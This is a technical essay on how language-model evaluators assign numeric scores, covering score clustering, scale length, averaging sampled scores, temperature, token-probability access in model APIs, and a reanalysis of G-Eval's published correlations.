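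For English-to-German translations, the kurtosis of Gemma's scores rose from 0.27 to 128 after tuning, while that of the human scores was 1.48. Sato and colleagues conclude that tuning increases the bias, but their results vary by task and model. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar correction but in only 15 of the 28 on translation. In translation, it rose for all seven language pairs with Gemma and for one with Qwen.

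They also acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. An untuned model may not be following the request to rate anything, in which case its varied scores are close to random. Tuned models correlated better with human ratings in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons, despite the clustering. So tuning is a measured cause of the clustering for some models and tasks, but using an untuned model is not a remedy.

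### Round numbers and habits from human text

The tendency of models to give round numbers on long scales is well measured, but its cause is still conjecture. Stureborg and colleagues note that people also prefer round numbers, and that school and university grades also rarely fall between 1 and 60. A model could have learned both patterns from human writing, though they call how this might happen an open question.

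The results before and after tuning don't settle whether training on ordinary text is enough to make a model's scores cluster. If it were, the scores of untuned models should cluster as well, and in many comparisons they clustered less. But a model that hardly follows the rating instructions may not show this tendency even if it has learned it.

GPT-5-mini seems to have a similar preference on short scales. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2 it usually gave 7.0 rather than the maximum, and on the range from 1.3 to 2.04 it often gave 2.0. But on the range from 3.7 to 4.7, where the only whole number, 4, is in the lower half, its most common score was 4.6. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model does not consistently adjust its most common scores to the ends of the range, and say that the mechanism is unclear.

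### Rubrics that describe only whole-number levels

A typical rubric defines a 3 and a 4 but not a 3.5, so an evaluator may give whole numbers because those are the only scores with descriptions. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

Descriptions affect which scores a model uses. In tests by Kim and colleagues with a range from 6.2 to 7.2, telling GPT-5-mini when to give the maximum had much more effect than listing the allowed scores. When the prompt listed every score in steps of 0.1, the model gave the maximum to 72.4% of its answers on a set of math problems. When a separate version told it to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer, the figure was 95.4%. On open-ended chat prompts, the figures were 3.0% with the list and 24.2% with the instruction, so most answers still didn't get the maximum.

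GPT-4 also agreed more closely with human ratings when the scale included explicit in-between levels. Stureborg and colleagues had it rate summaries on a scale of 1.0, 1.33, 1.67, 2 and so on. The average Kendall's tau was 0.413, compared with 0.339 for whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model presumably used at least some of the fractions.

Scores can cluster without a detailed rubric. Sato and colleagues' translation prompt asked for a score "on a continuous scale" and described only the two ends, but the tuned models still gave scores around 8. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the overall score histograms of most evaluators changed little when the order of the rubric's levels or the labels for the scores changed. The exception was Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models.

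### Does a longer scale cure clustering?

A longer scale gives an evaluator more values to choose from, but the evaluator may not use them. GPT-4's scores out of 100 are an example, as most of them fell on a few round numbers in the top third of the scale. Stureborg and colleagues compared the agreement of its single scores with human ratings on three scales:

| Kendall's tau, GPT-4 on SummEval | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
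|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.332 | 0.362 | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.339 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.450 | 0.433 | 0.366 | 0.462 | 0.428 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.463 | 0.423 | 0.308 | 0.339 | 0.383 |

Moving from a 5-point scale to a 10-point scale improved agreement with human raters on all four qualities. Tau-b tends to be higher for coarse scores with many ties, so the gain is unlikely to be an artefact of the measure. Moving to 100 points brought a further improvement only on coherence, and agreement on relevance fell back to its 5-point level.

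Later studies disagree about how long the scale should be. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate the same 150 items on three scales. Raters could give fractions on every scale, so in principle a longer one was no more precise. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike rank correlations, also falls when one side scores consistently higher. Agreement between the average human and the average model was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, agreement was highest on the 0 to 10 scale, but each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so differences within a single benchmark are rough.

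Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, matched human ratings slightly better on finer scales. The models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity. After conversion to a 1 to 7 scale, their scores differed from the average human rating by 0.44 points on the finer scales (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) and by 0.55 on the coarser ones (1 to 7, and −3 to 3). The benefit varied across models. Some of it may come from less rounding, because even a perfect evaluator restricted to whole numbers would miss an average human rating by about a quarter of a point.

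The widest comparison of scoring scales is by Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, a paper on combining several evaluators' scores. They tested scales of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 with small open models on summaries, dialogue, chatbot replies, reasoning and translations. In 30 combinations of dataset and model, each scale had the highest correlation with human ratings at least once.

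Every range won at least once, so no range won everywhere. But this is weaker evidence than it seems for each model and task having its own best range. If all five ranges were equally good and chance picked each winner, the probability that every range would win at least one of 30 comparisons would be over 99%.

Liu, James and colleagues ran a better test by checking whether a choice made on one set of texts still works on another. For each of 24 combinations, they used validation data to choose both the range and the way of reading the score. The average Spearman correlation on new texts was 0.187, compared with 0.181 for always using averaged scores on a 1–10 scale and 0.149 for always using them on a 1–5 scale. Switching from 1–5 to 1–10 therefore gave most of the improvement without any tuning.

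The longer scale was not better on every dataset, however. These are the Spearman correlations of the best single evaluator on each:

| Dataset | 1–5 | 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.469 | 0.566 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 0.468 | 0.446 |
| HelpSteer2 (chatbot replies) | 0.409 | 0.385 |
| WMT MQM (translations) | 0.141 | 0.180 |
| ROSCOE (reasoning) | 0.264 | 0.077 |

The large drop on ROSCOE comes from only 151 texts. On average across the 24 combinations, 1–10 did better than 1–5, while Li and colleagues found that 0–10 did worst of three scales. Both results may be right, because Li and colleagues used mostly larger models and a measure that penalizes differences in level as well as in order. But neither result shows which scale length is safe to use for a new task without checking it against some human ratings.

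## What does averaging do to a score, and how many samples does it need?

Suppose an evaluator scores two texts from 1 to 5. It gives text A a 2 with probability 0.4 and a 3 with probability 0.6. It gives text B a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding prints a 3 for both, but the averages differ:

$$0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.6 \qquad\qquad 0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 4 = 3.4$$

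Averaging turns the tie into a gap of 0.8 points. The gap is useful only if the evaluator leaned towards a 4 for B because B is better, and averaging can't show whether that was the reason.

### How large is the sampling error?

With token probabilities the two averages are exact. Without them, the user has to estimate each average from repeated answers to the same prompt, and the estimate will be off by a random amount. The typical size of this error is the standard error:

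$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score distribution and $m$ is the number of samples. For both A and B, $\sigma = \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} = 0.49$.

| Samples per text | Standard error for A or B | Step between possible averages | Possible averages from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 21 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 81 |
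| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 401 |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Sampling never puts A and B in the wrong order, because A's average can't rise above 3 and B's can't fall below it. With five samples of each, they tie only if all ten answers are 3s, which happens 0.6% of the time.

Texts with closer mean scores are much harder to rank. Suppose text C gets a 3 or a 4 with equal probability, for a mean of 3.5. With 20 samples each of B and C, C has the higher average about 68% of the time, the lower average about 21% of the time, and otherwise ties with B. Ranking C higher 95% of the time would take about 140 samples of each.

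Real score distributions can be wider than these. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate chatbot replies from 1 to 9, giving only a score. The standard deviation of its score distributions averaged 0.8 to 0.9 points, depending on the dataset. With that much spread, 20 samples leave a standard error of about 0.2 points and five samples leave about 0.4. (The distributions were narrower when the model wrote an explanation first.)

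The number of samples per summary matters less when comparing whole systems. Suppose a system wrote 100 summaries, all with B's score distribution. One random sample per summary gives a system average of about 3.4, with a standard error of 0.05. Greedy decoding gives exactly 3.00, and scoring more summaries would not change that.

### Averaging needs some spread

A simple model shows when averaging can recover fine differences in quality. It is an illustration, not a finding about language models. Suppose each text has a true quality $q$, which need not be a whole number. Each time the evaluator scores the text, it adds some random noise to $q$ and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$, the probability of score $k$ is

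$$P(k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{k + 0.5 - q}{\tau}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{k - 0.5 - q}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

Take two texts with qualities 3.2 and 3.4. The most probable score is 3 for both at every noise level in this table, but the averages depend on the noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average for quality 3.2 | Average for quality 3.4 | Gap |
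|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 3.11 | 3.34 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 0.20 |

With noise of 0.5, the text of quality 3.2 gets a 2 about 8% of the time, a 3 about 64% of the time and a 4 about 27% of the time. Those answers average almost exactly 3.2. With noise of 0.1, the same text needs an upward error of 0.3, or three standard deviations, to get a 4. This happens about once in 700 tries, so nearly all the answers are 3s. The text of quality 3.4 needs an error of only 0.1 and gets a 4 about 16% of the time.

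More noise therefore makes the average more accurate here, because it pushes some answers over the rounding boundary, and does so more often when the quality is closer to that boundary. Audio engineers use the same effect, called dithering, when they add noise to a signal before rounding it.

Too little noise also distorts the size of the differences. With noise of 0.1, texts of quality 3.0 and 3.2 both average 3.00 to two decimals, while texts of quality 3.4 and 3.6 average 3.16 and 3.84. The exact averages still rank all four texts correctly, since the text of quality 3.2 averages 3.001. But 20 sampled scores for that text would all be 3 about 97% of the time.

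If the evaluator gives a text a 3 with probability 1, its average score is 3 no matter how many samples one draws. Averaging therefore leaves a large group of such texts tied.

Averaging does not remove a constant offset either. If the evaluator adds half a point to every text's score before noise of 0.5 is applied, the two texts average 3.70 and 3.90. More samples only give more precise estimates of those wrong values. The offset doesn't affect correlations with human ratings, but it can change which texts pass a fixed cutoff.

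The ends of the scale cause a smaller error. An evaluator can't give more than a 5, so for a text of quality 5.0 the noise can only lower the score. With noise of 0.5, its average score is 4.84.

The model assumes that errors are random and centred on the true quality, but a language model's errors may not be. In Fujinuma's tests, the smaller Qwen models tended to output the digit 2 whether it stood for a middling summary or the worst one. This bias moves the average towards 2, so its decimals may reflect the language model's bias towards certain digits as much as the quality of the text.

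### Why the mean and not the mode?

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a decision theory problem. It starts with the probability that a person would give each possible rating. The best single guess then depends on how one penalizes errors.

Write $Y$ for the unknown human rating and $v$ for the guess. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

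$$E[(Y - v)^2] = \text{Var}(Y) + (E[Y] - v)^2$$

The guess doesn't affect the variance, and the second part is zero when $v$ is the mean, so the mean is the best guess under squared error. If only an exact match counts, the chance of success is $P(Y = v)$, so the best guess is the mode. Under absolute error, which counts a miss of two points as twice as bad as a miss of one, the best guess is the median.

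Lukasik and colleagues give the example of a one-line keyboard review whose star rating is hard to guess. The model gives 1 star a probability of 0.3, 3 stars 0.3 and 5 stars 0.4. The three rules then work out as follows:

| Guess | Chance of an exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 0.40 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| 3 (median) | 0.30 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 0 | 1.44 | 2.76 |

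The mode is the better guess for matching the rating exactly, since the mean is never exactly right. The mean has lower squared error because it avoids the mode's large misses, but it hides that the model splits its probability between a very good rating and a very bad one.

According to *TRACT* (2025), a paper on training LLM judges, ordinary decoding implicitly minimizes the number of inexact matches by printing the most probable answer. This is a poor fit for ratings because it treats all wrong scores alike, even though a 4 is a much better guess than a 1 when the human rating is 5.

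Researchers usually test evaluators by correlation, and the mean is also the best choice for Pearson's r. Let $\mu$ be the mean human rating that one would expect for each text. For any scoring rule $v$ that depends only on the text,

$$r(v, Y) = r(v, \mu) \times \frac{\text{sd}(\mu)}{\text{sd}(Y)}$$

because the rest of the variation in $Y$ is unrelated to the score. The fraction is the same for every rule, so the correlation is highest when $r(v, \mu) = 1$, which is true of the mean itself. Lukasik and colleagues cite a similar result for ranking: the mean is the best score if misordering two texts costs more the further apart their true ratings are. Neither result covers Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, so for the measures in the G-Eval paper's SummEval results the theory is only suggestive.

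All of this also depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. If a model gives a text a 4 with probability 0.4, people should give such texts a 4 about 40% of the time. Lukasik and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation for a model trained to predict text, since that training rewards accurate probabilities. But the models usually used as evaluators have also been trained to follow instructions, which may not preserve that accuracy. This further training narrowed the score distributions in some of Sato and colleagues' tests.

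Training a model on human scores does not guarantee a good average either. According to *TRACT*, if a model is trained in the ordinary way, by raising the probability of the correct digit, its averaged answers can still have a high squared error. This is because the training treats a wrong answer one point away the same as one four points away, while squared error penalizes the larger miss more.

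In Lukasik and colleagues' experiments, the gains over greedy decoding shrank as models grew, and larger models also gave less varied answers. On Amazon product reviews, the entropy of the answers, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer, fell from 1.06 for the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 to 0.36 for the largest. This fits the rounding model, in which averaging changes the score little when nearly all the answers agree, but the gains may also have shrunk because larger models' single answers are better.

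### Are five samples enough?

Chiang and Lee used 20 samples in their main experiments and five in some later ones. They say in an appendix that G-Eval is "quite robust" to the number of samples when there are at least five. This remark is weak evidence by itself, but a calculation shows why it could be true.

Sampling error lowers Pearson's r because it adds random variation to the evaluator's scores. Let $V$ be the variance of the exact averages across texts, and $\sigma^2$ the typical variance of the score distribution for one text. Then the correlation with $m$ samples is roughly

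$$r_m = r_\infty \sqrt{\frac{V}{V + \sigma^2/m}}$$

where $r_\infty$ is the correlation that exact averages would have. The loss therefore depends on how much the texts differ compared with how much the answers vary for a single text:

| Samples per text | Share of $r_\infty$ if $V = \sigma^2$ | Share of $r_\infty$ if $V = \sigma^2/4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 45% |
| 5 | 91% | 75% |
| 20 | 98% | 91% |

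Five samples give most of the possible correlation when the texts' average scores differ a lot, but lose a quarter of it when the averages are close together. Comparing only summaries of the same article will often be closer to the second case, because those summaries differ less than summaries of 100 different articles do. The number of samples needed for a correlation pooled across articles may therefore be too small for one calculated within each article.

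Lukasik and colleagues measured the effect of sample size directly. They had three sizes of PaLM 2 rate how similar two sentences are, from 0 to 5, and compared the answers with human ratings. The table gives the root mean squared error, a typical distance from the human rating that counts large misses more heavily:

| PaLM 2 model | Greedy decoding | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
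|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.078 | 1.044 | 1.036 | 1.028 | 1.021 |
| Middle | 0.685 | 0.679 | 0.669 | 0.660 | 0.652 |
| Largest | 0.628 | 0.624 | 0.613 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Eight samples gave at least three quarters of the improvement from 16. These results come from a temperature of 0.25, at which the answers vary little. At a temperature of 1, which G-Eval uses, the sampling error is larger, and the later samples should help more.

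Five to eight samples seem to be enough to roughly rank texts that differ clearly. Twenty is reasonable for finer comparisons, but two nearly equal texts will often still end up in the wrong order.

### What temperature does to the average

A low temperature moves the average towards the mode. At temperature $T$, each probability becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so A and B from the first example would average as follows:

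| Temperature | Average for A | Average for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.98 | 3.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 2.79 | 3.21 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 2.60 | 3.40 | 0.80 |

Lowering the temperature also makes the answers less random, but not enough to make up for the smaller gap here. Going from temperature 1 to 0.3 cuts the gap by about half, but reduces the standard deviation of the answers only from 0.49 to 0.40. Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores can therefore make the scores separate these texts less well.

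Chiang and Lee tested G-Eval's prompt, with its evaluation steps and its request for only a score, on ChatGPT at three temperatures. These are the pooled Pearson correlations with human ratings on SummEval:

| Temperature | Samples | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.356 | 0.290 | 0.261 | 0.263 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.394 | 0.256 | 0.288 | 0.334 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |

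The correlation was highest at temperature 1 for all four qualities, and Chiang and Lee conclude that G-Eval is not robust to temperature. But the last row repeats their main results, which used 20 samples, so both the temperature and the number of samples changed between the second row and the third. By the formula above, going from five samples to 20 could raise the correlation by 7% if the texts differ a lot and by 22% if they cluster. The correlation for coherence rose 14%, from 0.394 to 0.450, so the extra samples alone might account for it. The correlation for consistency rose 45%, which is harder to explain that way.

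The comparison between temperatures 0.3 and 0.7 is cleaner, since both used five samples. At 0.7, three of the correlations were higher and the one for consistency was lower. This is moderate evidence that a low temperature hurts G-Eval's averages, at least with this one model from 2023.

Lukasik and colleagues found that temperature had almost no effect on how well averaged scores correlated with human ratings. In the sentence-similarity task, the largest PaLM 2 model's averages had a Pearson correlation of 0.920 at temperature 0.25, 0.922 at 0.5 and 0.923 at 1. The smallest model's correlations were 0.790, 0.790 and 0.786. The low correlations that ChatGPT's averages had at low temperature therefore don't occur with all averaged scores. Lukasik and colleagues averaged 16 samples and used a different task and different models, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrasting results.

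### Token probabilities or repeated samples?

Using token probabilities takes a single call, whereas repeated sampling needs more computation. Token probabilities also let the user change the temperature afterwards by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling.

Drawing more samples adds less computation than it might seem to, because most of the computation in scoring a text goes into processing the prompt, which contains the whole text, while the answer is a few tokens at most. Lukasik and colleagues point out that a system can process the prompt once, store the result, and reuse it for every sample.

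Input costs less when repeated calls reuse a stored prompt. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol costs 2 dollars per million input tokens, 2.50 dollars per million to store them and 10 cents per million to reuse them. The input for one call with a 2,000-token prompt therefore costs 0.4 cents. Twenty separate calls cost 8 cents at the full price, but about 0.9 cents if the first call stores the prompt and the other 19 reuse it.

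Output can cost more than that if the model reasons before each answer. At 10 dollars per million output tokens, 500 tokens of reasoning in each of 20 answers would add 10 cents.

Token probabilities have problems of their own. Providers return only the most probable tokens at each position, and Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for model APIs, defines the relevant setting that way. If the listed scores cover a share $c$ of the probability, the error from leaving out the others is

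$$\text{average of listed scores} - \text{true average} = (1 - c) \times (\text{average of listed scores} - \text{average of missing scores})$$

A list of 20 tokens can include every score on a scale of 1 to 5, but not on a scale of 0 to 100. If the list covers 97% of the probability on the larger scale, the average could be off by as much as 3 points, though usually by much less.

Scores that take more than one token are a worse problem. Some models split numbers into single digits, so a 10 comes out as a 1 followed by a 0. Suppose such a model gives a text a 10 with probability 0.6, a 9 with 0.3 and an 8 with 0.1. The true average is 9.5. A program that reads only the first token would count each 10 as a 1 and report an average of 4.1. Wang and colleagues' scale of 1 to 9 and G-Eval's scale of 1 to 5 both avoid this.

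Decimal scores always take several tokens. One can compute the probability that the model gives to each value on a list, but the list may omit the values the model is most likely to produce. Lukasik and colleagues tried this with FLAN-T5, another Google model, on the sentence-similarity task, using 11 values from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Sampling had a lower error than the list at all three model sizes. For the largest model, the error was 0.676 with sampling, 0.713 with greedy decoding and 0.741 with the list.

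A probability-weighted average of the listed scores can be misleading when most of the model's answers are not on the list. Suppose nearly all of a model's answers are close to 0.7, which is not a listed score, and the listed scores all have about the same tiny probability. Their weighted average is then 2.5, while the samples average about 0.7.

Both methods also need a rule for answers that contain no valid score, such as a refusal. Wang and colleagues count these as a 1, the lowest score. With 20 samples, that rule can distort the average more than sampling error does. If 19 answers average 3.4 and one is a refusal, counting the refusal as a 1 lowers the average to 3.28. Leaving it out keeps the average at 3.4, but could hide that a model often refuses to rate certain texts. With token probabilities, dividing by the total probability of the valid scores has the same effect as leaving refusals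 out.

Sampling can also go wrong without any sign in the answers. In an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer wrote that some GPT-5 models used to reject any top_p other than 0.98. They had since begun to accept other values, but the developer could not tell whether OpenAI was applying those values or still using 0.98. A top_p of 0.98 excludes the least likely tokens, which make up roughly the last 2% of the probability. If a text has probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.05 for the scores 1 to 5, this would remove the 1s and raise the average from 3.33 to 3.38. More samples would not reduce this small error.

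### What model providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI does not provide token probabilities for its strongest general models. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without support for them or for a custom temperature or top_p. For the rest of the GPT-6 family, access depends on whether the user can turn off the reasoning the model does before answering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove all three settings from their requests unless reasoning is off.

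| Model | Can the user turn reasoning off? | Token probabilities and custom temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

A user in another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says OpenAI has not offered token probabilities for any reasoning model since o1-preview.

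A user who wants averaged scores from GPT-6 Astra therefore has to sample the score repeatedly, at whatever temperature OpenAI has chosen. Each sample also includes new reasoning about the text, which was not the case in the original G-Eval.

Even when a model officially supports token probabilities, requests for them may fail. One developer in the thread on GPT-5.2 tested four models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternative tokens. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the printed token but gave a server error when the developer requested two or more alternatives. If the model prints a 3, computing an average also requires the probabilities of the 2 and the 4. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

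Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list of probabilities when used with structured output, a setting that forces a model's answer into a fixed format. The older GPT-4.1 did return them. Evaluation tools often use structured output so that a program can find the score easily. A tool that falls back on the printed digit when the list is empty would then report single scores without the user noticing.

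OpenAI now also sells the Decisions API, a service for short judgments that runs on GPT-6 Luna and left beta in October 2026. It can answer yes-or-no questions, choose from a list, or score text against a rubric. Willison (2026), in *Release*, asked it whether a photo of pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0. For a yes-or-no criterion, a user can treat that probability as an averaged score, with yes as 1 and no as 0. At release, the service cost 10 cents per million input tokens, and output was free.

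Google documents token probabilities for its Gemini models. A user who runs an open-weight model directly can read the probability of every token and set any temperature. Wang and colleagues did this with Llama, Mistral and Prometheus models. To get a score without any reasoning, they wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, up to where the rating belonged, and read the probabilities of the next token.

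## Did averaging help in the original G-Eval experiment?

Liu and colleagues tested averaging on SummEval by comparing G-Eval with a version that used single scores. With GPT-3.5, averaging raised the mean Spearman correlation over the four qualities from 0.346 to 0.401 but barely changed Kendall's tau, which went from 0.317 to 0.320. With GPT-4, whether averaging helped depends on the measure, since it raised Spearman's rho from 0.502 to 0.514 but lowered tau from 0.446 to 0.418.

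SummEval is the only collection on which they made this comparison. Their results for Topical-Chat and QAGS include no version without averaging.

### Results for each quality

Each cell gives the correlation for single scores and then for averaged scores, as printed in the published paper:

| Model and measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rho | 0.359 → 0.440 | 0.361 → 0.386 | 0.339 → 0.424 | 0.327 → 0.385 |
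| GPT-3.5, tau | 0.313 → 0.335 | 0.344 → 0.318 | 0.323 → 0.347 | 0.288 → 0.293 |
| GPT-4, rho | 0.560 → 0.582 | 0.501 → 0.507 | 0.505 → 0.506 | 0.511 → 0.547 |
| GPT-4, tau | 0.472 → 0.457 | 0.459 → 0.425 | 0.473 → 0.455 | 0.444 → 0.433 |

Averaging raised Spearman's rho on all four qualities with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but nearly all of the gain for GPT-4 came from coherence and relevance. It raised Kendall's tau on three of the four qualities with GPT-3.5 and lowered it on all four with GPT-4.

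The single score from GPT-3.5 was presumably the most probable digit, since Liu and colleagues ran that model at temperature 0. They do not say how they got a single score from GPT-4. It could have been the most common of the 20 sampled answers, just one of those answers, or the answer from a separate run at temperature 0.

This matters because one random answer is noisier than the most common one. If the single score was a random answer, averaging would have helped by removing that noise as well as by breaking ties. The small gain suggests that there was little noise to remove. By the earlier formula for sampling error, a 3% gain over one random answer would mean that GPT-4's repeated scores for a summary varied only about a quarter as much as its average scores varied between summaries. Either GPT-4 was very consistent, or the single score was steadier than a random answer.

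The comparison also leaves out Pearson's r, the measure for which theory most clearly favours the mean.

### The printed averages understate the gain in Spearman's rho

The faulty 0.514 average for G-Eval with GPT-4 also distorts this comparison. In the May 2023 version, Liu and colleagues printed averages for single scores that match the four qualities beside them, but the averages for the full method are too low for both models. The published paper has new fluency figures for GPT-4 and the same old averages. Recomputing everything from the four qualities gives these results (changes calculated before rounding):

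| Source of the averages | rho, single | rho, averaged | Change | tau, single | tau, averaged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, as printed | 0.346 | 0.401 | +0.055 | 0.317 | 0.320 | +0.003 |
| GPT-3.5, recomputed | 0.346 | 0.409 | +0.062 | 0.317 | 0.323 | +0.006 |
| GPT-4, as printed | 0.502 | 0.514 | +0.012 | 0.446 | 0.418 | −0.028 |
| GPT-4, recomputed, May version | 0.502 | 0.523 | +0.020 | 0.446 | 0.423 | −0.022 |
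| GPT-4, recomputed, published version | 0.519 | 0.536 | +0.016 | 0.462 | 0.442 | −0.020 |

So averaging did slightly better than the printed averages show, on both measures and with both models, but the direction of each change stays the same.

The new fluency figures are a bigger concern. The revision also raised GPT-4's Spearman correlation for fluency without averaging from 0.438 to 0.505, so averaging now adds only 0.001 instead of 0.017. Liu and colleagues do not explain the revision, which is larger than any gain GPT-4 got from averaging.

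Chiang and Lee found that the released prompt for fluency asked for a score from 1 to 3. With only three whole numbers to choose from, at least a third of random pairs tie, so averaging had many ties to break. In the published figures, averaging still barely changed the Spearman correlation for fluency, though it is unclear whether those figures come from the same prompt.

### Can ties explain the fall in Kendall's tau?

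Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in Kendall's tau to ties, since tau counts a tied pair as neither concordant nor discordant. They argue that single scores can therefore get a higher tau without being better, and they warn against comparing that tau with those of other metrics. They think the rise in Spearman's rho shows that averaged scores capture finer differences.

G-Eval took its method of calculating correlations from UniEval. Gao and colleagues observe that researchers often adopt the conventional measures without much attention to how they differ. The code that Zhong (2022) released with UniEval uses a standard statistics function that computes tau-b by default. Tau-b penalizes an evaluator's ties only by enlarging the denominator. It penalizes a wrong order more heavily, because a wrong order also reduces the numerator.

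Suppose people rank four summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 from worst to best. An evaluator gives the same summaries whole-number scores of 3, 3, 3 and 4, and averaged scores of 2.9, 3.1, 3.0 and 4.0. The whole-number scores tie three pairs of summaries. The averaged scores put two of those pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order.

| Scores | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau-b | Pairwise accuracy, half credit for ties |
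|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.775 | 0.707 | 0.75 |
| 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 4.0 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.83 |

Tau-b falls even though the averages get more pairs right than wrong, while the other two measures rise. The GPT-4 results show the same pattern, so the explanation could in principle account for them.

How accurate does tie-breaking have to be before tau-b rises? Let $t$ be the share of pairs that the whole-number scores tie, and $p$ the share of those pairs that the averages then order correctly. If people tie no pairs, and averaging leaves the order of all other pairs alone, then

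$$\tau_{\text{after}} = \tau_{\text{before}}\sqrt{1-t} + t(2p - 1)$$

The first term is what remains of the old agreement once tau-b no longer gives the evaluator its allowance for ties. The second is what the new distinctions add. Tau-b rises only if

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau_{\text{before}}}{2\left(1 + \sqrt{1-t}\right)}$$

In the example, $t$ is 0.5 and $\tau_{\text{before}}$ is 0.707, so the averages have to break more than about 71% of the ties correctly for $\tau$ to rise. Pairwise accuracy with half credit rises if they break more than 50% correctly.

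### Were the new distinctions mostly noise?

The fall in tau-b doesn't by itself show that averaging made GPT-4's scores worse, but it does limit how accurate the new distinctions can have been. Coherence is the best quality for estimating this, because the human ratings tie only about 10% of pairs. GPT-4's tau went from 0.472 to 0.457. Liu and colleagues do not report how many pairs the single scores tied, so the table tries three possibilities:

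| Pairs tied by single scores | Accuracy needed to raise tau-b | Accuracy implied by the actual result | Accuracy on pairs already ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 60% | 78% |
| 50% | 64% | 62% | 83% |
| 70% | 65% | 64% | 93% |

The upper half of this range is plausible. Deutsch and colleagues examined GEMBA, which also asks GPT-4 to score quality, but of translations. GEMBA gave the same score to both translations in 47% to 70% of pairs from the same source text, depending on the languages.

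On these assumptions, the averages ordered about 60% to 64% of the formerly tied pairs the same way people did. An evaluator would get 62% right if it ordered about a quarter of the pairs correctly and chose at random for the rest. Many of the new distinctions were therefore probably noise, but the averages did contain some information about which of two tied summaries was better.

The estimate is rough because it applies a formula for one set of summaries to an average over 100 articles and ignores pairs that switched order after averaging. The human ratings are noisy too. Two summaries may differ by a third of a point because one of the three experts gave one of them a point more, so some of the "wrong" distinctions may be errors in the human order.

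The Spearman results also count against pure noise, because breaking ties at random lowers rho as well. In the four-summary example, putting the three tied summaries in random order gives an average rho of 0.60, well below the 0.775 for leaving them tied. For a more realistic case, suppose GPT-4 gave an article's 16 summaries one 2, five 3s, eight 4s and two 5s. This is what random tie-breaking would do to coherence on average, again assuming that people tie no pairs:

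| Coherence scores from GPT-4 | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores (reported) | 0.560 | 0.472 |
| Ties broken at random (calculated) | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Averaged scores (reported) | 0.582 | 0.457 |

The averaged scores did much better than random tie-breaking on both measures. But if GPT-4's single score was one randomly sampled answer, some of the improvement would come from steadier scores rather than better tie-breaking.

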